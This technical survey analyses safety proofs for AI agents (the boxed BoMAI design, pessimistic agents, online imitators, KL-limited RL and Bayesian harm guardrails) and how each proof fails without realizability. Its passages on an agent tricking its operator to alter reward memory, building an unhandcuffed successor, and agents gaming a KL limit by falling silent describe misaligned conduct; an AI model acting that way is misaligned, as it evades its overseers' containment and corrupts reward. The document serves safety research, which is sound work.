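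Whether the agent keeps obeying depends on its prior. Suppose that for every n, one hypothesis predicts such messages until step 10^n and a real reward for obedience afterward. Suppose also that these hypotheses have fairly high prior weights and that all others make Morse code very unlikely. Then, after a message has been repeated a few times, the agent gives the promise a probability of at least 1/2. A broken promise refutes only one hypothesis, and the next message favors another, just as a new lucky classifier replaced each one that failed.

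The agent stops obeying only when the promised rewards are too far away. Roughly, at step t it accepts a loss of 1 now for an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 at step 10t. This seems worthwhile while 5γ^(9t) is greater than 1, or until t is about 0.18/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99999, the agent obeys for about 17,900 steps. Those steps carry about 16% of the total weight it places on its lifetime. This share doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, so the regret doesn't shrink either.

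No hypothesis here contains a trap, because under each one an action's consequences last for a limited time. The class is learnable, and the agent would do well if any hypothesis in it were true. The agent fails because the class doesn't include an environment in which promised rewards never arrive.

This agent is less artificial than one with a built-in flaw, since it reasons correctly from its prior. But the prior is contrived, because it favors promises that come true over equally simple hypotheses in which the messages mean nothing or obedience is punished. Solomonoff's prior would give those alternatives comparable weight. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem about repeated bits suggests that Solomonoff's prior might resist this kind of deception when it is used only for prediction. It is an open question whether an agent that maximizes reward would also resist it, because a small probability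 of a very large reward can outweigh a confident prediction that nothing will happen.

### Regret bounds that need no true hypothesis

Some algorithms have regret bounds that hold without any assumption about how the environment produces losses. In an adversarial bandit problem, the losses of k actions at each of n steps can be any numbers between 0 and 1, even if an opponent chooses them to make the agent do badly. The agent sees only the loss of the action it takes.

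A standard algorithm called Exp3 solves the off-policy problem by choosing actions at random. After each action, it divides the loss by the probability with which it chose that action, and records a loss of zero for the others. If an action has a loss of 0.5 and the algorithm chooses it one time in ten, it records 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The estimates are therefore right on average for every action, without a model of the world. Exp3 then makes each action's probability fall exponentially with its estimated total loss, as in prediction with expert advice.

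With a suitable setting, the algorithm's expected total loss over n steps with k actions exceeds that of the best single action by at most √(2nk ln k). For two actions and a million steps, this is about 1,665, or less than 0.002 per step. An agent with this guarantee would play Y at most about 1,665 times on average in the alternating environment. With the false promises, where losses range from 0 to 11, the bound is about 18,300 plays, or less than 2% of the steps.

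The guarantee only compares the agent with a single fixed action, which may be a poor policy. It is weaker still when the environment reacts to the agent's earlier actions. The bound then compares the agent's costs with those of the fixed action at each step, given the history that the agent actually produced. It ignores how the history would have differed if the agent had taken that action all along, so the agent that rejects false promises would also reject true ones.

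The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Suppose a player earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating would earn 600,000 over a million rounds. But whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting in that round earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating. To keep its regret below 1,665, the agent can cooperate in at most about 8,300 rounds on average. The opponent then defects nearly all the time as well, so any agent that satisfies the regret bound earns at most about 207,000.

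If the environment has a short memory, the agent can avoid this by repeating each action for many steps before choosing again. With tit-for-tat, only the first round of each block depends on the previous block. Running Exp3 on blocks of 100 rounds limits the expected shortfall, compared with always cooperating, to about 26,700, so the agent earns at least 573,000 in expectation. But the designer has to know roughly how long an action's effects last, and longer effects require longer blocks and give weaker guarantees. No block is long enough when effects can last forever, as in Heaven and Hell.

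## Where the benignity proof for a boxed, myopic agent breaks

An agent can predict well and collect a lot of reward and still be dangerous, because one way to collect reward is to take control of whatever provides it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed to have no use for power outside the room where it works. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) revises BoMAI's prior. Both papers prove, under two assumptions, that BoMAI eventually plans with a harmless model of the world. One assumption is realizability, which the proof uses at several points.

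### A sealed room and a short horizon

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator responds by entering text and a reward between 0 and 1. The interaction runs in episodes of m steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize expected reward within the current episode only. The operator can open the door at any time, but this ends the episode, with rewards of 0 for the remaining steps. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

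Cohen and colleagues sketch a building in which the operator sits in a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. If air leaks into the vacuum, explosives destroy the whole setup. They think a nation or a large company could afford the building.

The room is meant to remove the incentive to seek power. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and BoMAI has received all of its rewards, so gaining influence outside can't increase the reward it is maximizing.

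At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior weight and follows the best policy for that model. In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. BoMAI calculates the expected information gain from such an episode about the world and the mentor's policy. It hands over control with a probability equal to that gain times a constant η, capped at 1.

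### A price on memory

The room doesn't solve the problem by itself, because BoMAI plans with a learned model that may be wrong about where rewards come from. One world-model might identify the reward with the number the operator enters, and another with the number stored in the computer's memory. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so on-policy data can't distinguish them. But under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually alters the memory.

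Cohen and colleagues try to make such models improbable from the start. Each world-model in their class is a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the program can use only the other, which has ℓ cells. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode needs some of these cells, while a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can compute those changes later in the unlimited memory.

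The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra cell divides the weight by 100. In the 2021 version, the weight also falls as the program's number of internal states grows, and doubling that number lowers the weight as much as adding one cell.

### Two assumptions and a proof

A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that does not depend on what the current episode's actions cause outside the room. The predicted rewards and the feature must have identical probabilities for every possible sequence of actions.

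This kind of safety is narrow because BoMAI may still mislead the operator to get a higher reward. Commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post about the proposal, Wei Dai worried that the operator might leave the room with persuasive but harmful ideas and spread them.

The proof also needs a measure of accuracy. A model is ε-accurate after a given episode if its predictions for BoMAI's own policy are within ε of the truth in total variation distance. This distance, taken over all future events, shrinks to zero in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

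The two assumptions are:

- **Prior Support.** The true environment μ is in the model class M, and the mentor's true policy is in the class of policies that BoMAI considers.
- **Space Requirements.** If ε is small enough, then with probability 1 every non-benign model that is ε-accurate uses more memory than μ.

According to the Eventual Benignity theorem, the probability that BoMAI chooses only benign world-models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

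The proof is by contradiction. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) shows that the predictions of the most probable hypothesis merge with the truth if the class is countable and contains the truth. BoMAI's chosen model is therefore ε-accurate from some episode on. By a separate lemma, if β is small, the chosen model will probably never use more memory than μ after some point. Suppose BoMAI chose a non-benign model in a late episode. That model would be ε-accurate, so by the Space Requirements assumption it would use more memory than μ, which contradicts the lemma.

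The ceiling rests on a fact about likelihood ratios. Let ρ be the weighted average of all the models that use more memory than μ. As with the Bayesian mixture, the ratio ρ(x)/μ(x) has an expected value of at most 1 if the data come from μ. Hutter derives from this that the ratio reaches a level c infinitely often with probability at most 1/c. A model in ρ can be the most probable only when the ratio is at least w(μ)/w(ρ), where w(ρ) is the total prior weight of the models in ρ. Making β smaller raises this threshold without limit.

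The required β can be extremely small. Suppose the prior multiplies β^ℓ by a separate weight for each program, and the program for μ has weight 2^-100. Then w(ρ)/w(μ) is about 2^100 × β, so keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires β to be less than 10^-32.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long BoMAI can take to become benign. Hutter gives a simple example of why merging can take arbitrarily long. One hypothesis predicts 1s forever, and another predicts n 1s followed by 0s forever. If the second is true but the agent prefers the first, the agent will be wrong about the distant future for n steps, and n can be any number.

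### Removing the true environment from the class

If M does not contain μ, Hutter's merging theorem no longer applies, so BoMAI's chosen model may never become ε-accurate. The Space Requirements assumption covers only ε-accurate models. If there are none, the assumption is vacuously true, and a non-benign model could use very little memory without violating it. The assumption also compares each model's memory use with μ's, but μ's memory use is undefined if no program in the class computes μ.

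Even a model very close to the truth is not enough, because total variation distance covers the whole future, and small errors that never stop add up to the largest possible distance. Between the fair coin and the model that gives heads a probability of 0.51, the distance is 0.01 for a single toss, about 0.08 for 100 tosses, about 0.68 for 10,000 tosses, and more than 0.99 for 100,000 tosses. Over an infinite future it is exactly 1, because the long-run share of heads is below 0.505 with probability 1 for the fair coin and probability 0 under the model.

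More data doesn't help, because infinitely many tosses always remain. Ryabko notes that any two coins with different biases are separated in this way, and that a model this far from the truth can still predict well on average. By BoMAI's standard of accuracy, a bias of 0.51 is as bad as 0.99. A wrong model can be ε-accurate only if its errors die out, as they do for a model that is wrong about the next hundred episodes and exactly right afterward.

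The definition of a benign model is just as strict. A model that is slightly wrong about how often the operator gives a reward of 1 may not match any real feature exactly, and it then counts as non-benign even if planning with it is safe. So when an agent is misspecified, a model's failure to meet the definition is weak evidence of danger.

The ceiling on memory fails for a different reason. The expected value of a likelihood ratio stays at or below 1 only if the model in the denominator is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a light model gives heads a probability of 0.5 while a heavier one gives it 0.55. Both are wrong, but the ratio of the heavier model's likelihood to the lighter one's typically grows by about 1.5% per toss, reaching around 3 million after 1,000 tosses. If the lighter model were true, the ratio would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever getting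 that large.

In the comments on the 2019 post, Paul Christiano suggested a simpler argument for the theorem that doesn't need the memory penalty. Whenever BoMAI acts on a bad model's false prediction, that model loses weight relative to the true one, so this can happen only finitely many times. Cohen replied that the aim was a proof that didn't rely on dangerous trial and error. Christiano's argument also assumes that the true environment is in the model class. If every model makes mistakes, a bad model can make a false prediction and still have the most weight.

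### What happens to the mentor

Eventual Benignity doesn't depend on how often the mentor takes over, but BoMAI's usefulness does. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, while it calls on the mentor less and less. If p is the probability that the mentor controls a given episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most

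η × Ent(w) / ( w(π^h) w(μ) ).

Here Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, the total amount that BoMAI could expect to learn, and w(π^h) is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The proof first bounds the exploration that BoMAI itself would expect, then uses dominance to extend the bound to the true environment. This bound is inversely proportional to both prior weights, whereas the bound on the Bayesian mixture's prediction error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(μ). If each weight is 2^-100, the entropy is 100 and η is 1, the exploration bound is about 10^62.

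If the truth has no prior weight, there is no limit on exploration, and the agent can explore too much or too little. Suppose the agent from earlier, which watches a fair coin and considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, sees one toss per episode. Whenever its two hypotheses are equally probable, it expects to gain 0.19 nats from the next toss, so with η = 1 it calls the mentor with a probability of 19%. The odds return to even infinitely often, so the agent never stops calling the mentor for good.

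If the coin instead lands heads 60% of the time, the agent becomes certain that the probability of heads is 0.8 and expects to learn nothing more. It gradually stops exploring, although both of its hypotheses are false. Similarly, in a richer environment, BoMAI could stop consulting the mentor while the mentor still knew how to earn more reward.

### How long the memory penalty lasts

A rough calculation, which is not from Cohen and colleagues' papers, shows how the ceiling could give way. Compare one model with a rival that uses Δ more cells but whose log loss is lower by an average of δ nats per episode. The memory penalty costs the rival Δ ln(1/β) nats, and it applies only once, in the prior. The better fit gains δ nats in every episode. The rival therefore overtakes after about

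Δ ln(1/β) / δ episodes.

For Δ = 1000, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the penalty is about 4,600 nats and the rival overtakes after about 46,000 episodes. A smaller β only delays this, and not by much, because the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/β. With β = 10^-32, the rival overtakes after about 740,000 episodes. When μ is in the class, no rival can have a lasting advantage over it, since no model has a lower expected log loss than the true environment.

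The agent may never settle on one model, either. Suppose the best model with ℓ memory cells loses 10/ℓ nats per episode more than the truth would, so that more memory always helps a little. With β = 0.01, the model that best balances fit and penalty has about 150 cells after 10,000 episodes and about 1,500 after a million. The chosen model's memory keeps growing without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

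This removes the support for the proof, but it does not show that the favored model would be malign. The rival model is favored because it better predicts what happens on-policy, which in a sealed room mostly means predicting the operator. Its extra memory cells could hold a more detailed model of how the operator thinks and types. Simulating the outside world during an episode would add to the memory penalty and shouldn't improve predictions of what happens in the room.

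David Krueger pointed out in a comment on the post that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. A detailed model of the operator might then be able to predict events outside the room with little extra memory. Wei Dai and Christiano suggested that a short program could simulate a universe containing intelligent beings who make accurate predictions in order to gain influence over BoMAI. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such models would dominate at some finite time, which he called very high. That estimate was for an earlier prior, which penalized computing time instead of memory. Under the current prior, such a simulation could still run between episodes, when memory use is not penalized.

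BoMAI also relies on one model at a time, whereas a pessimistic agent would consider several. When another model becomes more probable than the current one, BoMAI's plans can change completely from one episode to the next.

### Possible repairs

Since total variation over an infinite future is so demanding, one could ask for accuracy over only the next episode, which is as far ahead as BoMAI plans. If an episode consists of 100 coin tosses, the model with a bias of 0.51 is within 0.08 of the truth in total variation and could count as accurate. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) describes research, mostly in econometrics, on weaker kinds of convergence, also motivated by how demanding total variation is.

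This change makes the Space Requirements assumption harder to satisfy. Cohen and colleagues chose the strict definition of accuracy so that the assumption would apply to few models. Under the looser definition, the assumption requires every non-benign model that predicts a single episode well to exceed the memory ceiling.

A shorter horizon doesn't supply the missing convergence theorem either. Hutter reports bounds on the total error in predicting the next h steps when the true environment μ has prior weight w(μ). The bound is h × ln(1/w(μ)) for the Bayesian mixture and 21h/w(μ) for the most probable hypothesis. With a prior weight of 2^-100, these are about 69h and 3 × 10^31 × h. Both assume that μ is in the class, as does a related bound of 1/w(μ) in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005). Hutter says it is an exaggeration to claim that choosing the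 most probable model works even when the true environment is missing from the class, because the true environment must at least be close to some model in the class.

The proof still works under a weaker form of Prior Support. Suppose M contains a model ν₀ whose total log loss never exceeds that of μ by more than a constant C, on any history. Then every event is at most e^C times as likely under μ as under ν₀. Anything that happens with probability 1 under ν₀ therefore also happens with probability 1 under μ, so BoMAI's chosen model still becomes ε-accurate. The memory limit now depends on ν₀ instead of μ. The probability of exceeding this limit grows by a factor of at most e^C, which is about 22,000 for C = 10, and a smaller β can offset the increase. If the Space Requirements assumption also holds with ν₀ in place of μ, the theorem follows.

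The argument can work even if the true environment is outside the class, but the total error has to stay finite. The model with a bias of 0.51 loses an average of 0.0002 nats per toss compared with the fair coin, so its total loss reaches a limit of 10 nats after about 50,000 tosses. A tractable model of a human operator would almost certainly keep making small errors too.

The designer could also replace the ceiling lemma with a fixed memory limit, so that no model above the limit could ever win, whatever the true environment is. But the designer would have to choose the limit without knowing how much memory a good benign model needs, whereas the theorem lets β shrink until the penalty is severe enough. Alternatively, the designer could penalize memory use in every episode. In the example above, a per-episode penalty of more than 0.0001 nats per cell would keep the rival out permanently.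 However, the same penalty could exclude the true environment if it were in the class, and the weights would no longer follow Bayes' rule, so Hutter's theorem would not apply. Neither change makes the chosen model accurate, and an inaccurate non-benign model might need very little memory.

A more promising approach compares the models with each other instead of with the true environment. Suppose that for every non-benign model there is a benign one that uses less memory, has a similar weight apart from the memory penalty, and never exceeds the non-benign model's log loss by more than a fixed amount. With a small enough β, the benign model would always have the higher posterior weight, and BoMAI would never choose a non-benign model, even in the first episode. This argument holds for any true environment, but it depends entirely on the new assumption, which fails if some non-benign model predicts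 even slightly better in every episode than all the benign ones that use less memory. That could happen by accident when all the models are crude.

There is little evidence for any version of the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each. For tasks with two to four state variables, the widest layer of that network had between 8 and 24 units. For the two tasks with 24 variables, the widest layers had 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to handle, but Cohen and colleagues say it isn't conclusive. A closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

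### Versions that could run

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Prior Support forces the classes to be huge and makes BoMAI extremely intractable, since it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. They compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope designers can later add the room and the short horizon to a tractable agent, "with proper analysis and justification."

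In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen expected BoMAI to use rough models of the world and the mentor early on, and to far surpass human performance well before its simulations became exact. A practical version would also replace exhaustive planning with a method such as tree search, which examines only the more promising sequences of actions. Cohen said researchers would have to check whether each approximation breaks benignity. Cohen thought this would most likely happen if an approximation gave "optimization daemons", processes inside the system that pursue their own goals, a new way to arise.

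Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that BoMAI would be safe before the limit, even without an exact model. BoMAI gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this many times. BoMAI should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there, and once it believes this, it has no reason to pursue such plans. Cohen added in the discussion that BoMAI would have to be confused to be dangerous in this period, much like a self-driving car. Cohen could not think of a plausible model that was both dangerous and the most probable, but gave this little weight because the problem of the altered memory had taken months to notice.

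Christiano doubted that much can be learned from the theorem about agents people could run. The proof assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before the limit. Christiano also argued that if an algorithm becomes safe only because it eventually shifts to models that need impractical amounts of computation, its behavior in the limit is a poor guide to its behavior at any finite time. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI's safety depended on such a shift.

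## Pessimistic agents, imitators and Bayesian harm bounds

BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, so one bad model can mislead it. A more cautious agent would consider every model that is still plausible and plan for the worst of them. Researchers have used this idea to prove safety theorems for agents that seek reward, agents that imitate a person and filters that block dangerous actions. Nearly all of these theorems assume that the truth is among the models, but part of the protection for reward-seeking agents holds without that assumption.

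### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its world-models by posterior weight and selects from the top until the selected models hold more than a fraction β of the total weight. The agent calculates each policy's expected reward under each selected model, takes the lowest as that policy's worst-case value, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case value.

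Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor choose individual actions. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

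The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event E is any set of histories, each ending in the agent's latest action, that a program can recognize within the time and memory limits of the model class. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / ( c_E × w(μ) ),

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even notice when it happens.

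The proof uses a twin of the true environment μ. The twin behaves exactly like μ until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Its posterior weight therefore stays at c_E times that of μ until E happens. The probability that the weight of μ ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore probably stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor.

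The proof uses realizability twice. The class must contain μ for the proof to use μ's twin, and the lower bound on μ's posterior weight holds only if μ generated the data. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 2^-100 and c_E is 2^-20, a 99% guarantee needs 1 − β to be below about 10^-38. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period of mentor control could first raise the weight of μ.

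They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of calling the mentor goes to zero. These results assume that the classes contain both μ and the mentor's true policy, and they give no bound on how long either process takes.

### A danger that every model overlooks

Suppose a robot delivers glass vials and can go slow or fast. It earns a reward of 0.6 for a slow delivery, 1 for a fast one and 0.01 if the vial breaks. The vial actually breaks in 0.1% of slow deliveries and 60% of fast ones. But in the robot's three hypotheses, the chance of a break is 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.5% regardless of speed.

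The mentor has made 2,000 slow deliveries and broken two vials. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, they now have about 65%, 35% and 0.5%. Even under the worst hypothesis, going fast earns 0.995 on average, so the pessimistic agent goes fast and actually earns about 0.41. Raising β doesn't help once the agent is considering every hypothesis it has, and neither does experience. After 100 fast deliveries and 60 broken vials, nearly all the weight is on the worst hypothesis, and the agent still expects 0.995.

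Pessimism can still protect an agent whose models are all false, provided that one of the plausible models predicts enough harm from the risky action. Suppose we add a fourth hypothesis, under which breaks occur in 0.1% of slow deliveries and 70% of fast ones. It is also wrong, but it remains plausible because slow deliveries can't distinguish it from the original 0.1% hypothesis. The worst-case value of going fast then falls to about 0.31, and the robot stays slow.

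We can supply such models systematically by giving each of the three original hypotheses a twin with 1% as much prior weight that predicts zero reward forever once the robot has gone fast. Until the robot goes fast, no data can distinguish a hypothesis from its twin, so the twins together hold 1/101 of the posterior weight. If β is 0.995, the models that the agent ignores have less than 0.5% of the weight, so it always considers at least one twin and never goes fast on its own initiative. This holds for any true environment, as long as some hypothesis gives the data a positive probability. Cohen and Hutter don't state this version, but it keeps the central step of their proof and drops both of the steps that need μ.

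This protection requires the designer to include a twin for the dangerous event. If the same total weight were divided among twins for a million events, each would get about 10^-8. β would then have to be within about 10^-8 of 1, and the agent would avoid almost anything new, good or bad, or hand it over to the mentor. Without realizability, no theorem limits how often the agent calls the mentor. The protection can also end after the mentor goes fast once, because any later reward above zero refutes the twins.

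### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a newer agent with a safety proof that doesn't require the true environment to be in the model class. The agent maximizes ordinary expected reward under a mixture of models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models also allow a large loss, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

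The mixture contains every environment that a program can approximate from below, as Solomonoff's prior does for sequences. For any event that a short program can recognize, the mixture therefore includes models that fit all the data so far and predict a reward of −L forever after the event. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E. The theorem states that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

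for a certain constant C, the reward-maximizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required. A larger L also covers repetitions. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the reward-maximizing policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

Ebtekar and Cohen assume that μ is in the mixture. Their results on usefulness rely on this assumption, but this safety proof doesn't use it. The expected number of steps at which the agent defers to a mentor because of low confidence is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)), where γ is the discount factor. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 2^-100, that is about 6.9 million steps. If μ has no weight, the bound is infinite, and the agent could remain safe by handing nearly every decision to the mentor.

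The mixture is incomputable, so a real agent would need a smaller class that still contains the right pessimistic models. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Copying a demonstrator

Instead of planning, an agent could copy a trusted person, the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a posterior over policies the demonstrator might be following. It considers a policy plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives that action. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act. If one plausible policy gives left and right probabilities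 of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

The theorems assume that the class contains the demonstrator's true policy, with prior weight w(π^d). With probability at least 1 − α/w(π^d), that policy always remains in the plausible set. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

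|A| × ( 24/w(π^d) + 12 ) / α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. Asking therefore becomes rare. A further theorem covers whole events, such as an accident within the first t steps. As an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, so does its probability under the imitator while the true policy stays plausible, though possibly much more slowly.

These limits can be far too loose to be useful. In one simulation, the imitator learned to pick restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 possible policies and α = 10^-14. The theorem's limit for this setting is about 10^50. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average in 32,768 steps. About 12,300 of those steps involved a request from a client, and no client quit.

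Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that an imitator stays safe if the best approximation in its model class does, but they do not prove it.

Suppose, as in the earlier example with two wrong hypotheses, that a fair coin decides whether a demonstrator goes left or right, while the imitator's only policies go left 20% or 80% of the time. At first both policies are plausible, and the imitator asks for help with probability 0.6. If α is 0.01, one policy drops out of the plausible set as soon as the demonstrator has chosen one side four more times than the other, which takes 16 answers on average. The remaining policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator never asks again. Since it learns only from the demonstrator's choices, it keeps choosing one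 side 80% of the time forever. With α = 10^-14 the same thing happens after about 576 answers. So when the class is wrong, the fact that the imitator has stopped asking for help doesn't show that it copies the demonstrator correctly.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this limit may provide little safety when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, even if realizability holds.

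One reason is that closeness to the imitator doesn't imply closeness to the person. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1%. An agent that also presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

The main theorem uses twins again, this time with a harmful effect. For every model of the person, Solomonoff's class contains a variant that behaves identically until a new event E occurs, then switches to nearly optimal reward-seeking. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits, which is the combined length of programs for the reward function, for E and for a number used in the search for a good policy, plus a constant. No data from before E can rule the variants out, so they keep at least a fraction 2^-Δ of the weight. After E, an agent can therefore switch completely to reward-seeking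 while using at most about 0.69Δ nats in total, however long it goes on. If Δ is 30, a lifetime limit of 21 nats would allow this, even if the person would never behave that way.

More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

In an experiment, they trained agents to play a teacher in a conversation, with the language model Mixtral as both the base model and the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With a divergence limit of 20 nats per 256-token conversation, the agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of the 20 nats early on, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. Agents with a limit of 10 nats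 did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

With a divergence of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often, so the agents had probably moved further from human behavior than the limit suggested. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator and the result was harmless, but it shows that an agent can exploit the small divergence needed to switch to simple behavior.

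The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator of the 2021 paper. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. This argument needs realizability. If every plausible policy gives an action a probability of 20% but the demonstrator would never take it, an agent that always takes it has infinite divergence from the demonstrator but only 1.6 nats per step from the imitator.

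Nobody has a tractable version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set. They are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Upper limits on the probability of harm

A developer could also leave the agent unchanged and add a guardrail that rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive upper bounds on that risk from a posterior over theories, each of which assigns probabilities to the data and to a harmful event.

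If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm probability. With probability 1, there is a time after which the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true probability. By then the true theory has nearly all the posterior weight, so the guardrail can pick another theory only if that theory predicts a higher probability of harm. The theorem requires the true theory to have positive prior weight, and it doesn't specify when that time comes.

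If the observations depend on one another, the guardrail uses a plausible set defined as in the imitation paper. When α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action:

true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set.

The proof is short. The posterior weight of the true theory probably never falls far below its prior weight, so the theory stays in the set. The maximum over the set is therefore at least as large as the true theory's value.

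Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a game with ten actions and up to 25 steps. A hidden list of ten bits determined the average reward of each action, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games per setting, values of α near 1 allowed frequent explosions. Values near 0 blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. In between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior. With large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. For 99% confidence with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the theorem requires α below about 0.00001, which is in the very cautious range. The class always contained the true hypothesis, so the experiment measured how much reward is lost to caution but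 did not test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing.

For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence can replace a missing true theory. The bound then applies to the harm those theories predict, which may be far from the real harm. In the vial robot example, every hypothesis puts the risk of a fast delivery at 0.5% or less, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows fast deliveries whichever formula it uses. It would still allow them after 60 breaks in 100 fast deliveries, although even the most pessimistic hypothesis gives that record a probability of about 10^-110. Anyone comparing the forecasts with the results would see the problem at once, but only after the vials had broken.

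The paper lists this dependence on a complete true theory among its open problems. The hope is to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, like those people use when they think cautiously about what could go wrong.

### Moving the assumption elsewhere

Some later proofs make their main assumption about a mentor instead of the world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But the paper gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero if the class of possible mentor policies is learnable in the usual online sense.

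*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar model, in which an adversary picks the mentor's policy from a known class. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product over all steps, so a low average risk is not enough. With an extra risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is less than 0.005%. The total extra risk has to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows. A mentor's policy may be much simpler than the world, but a tractable class may still leave out the exact policy a human mentor follows.

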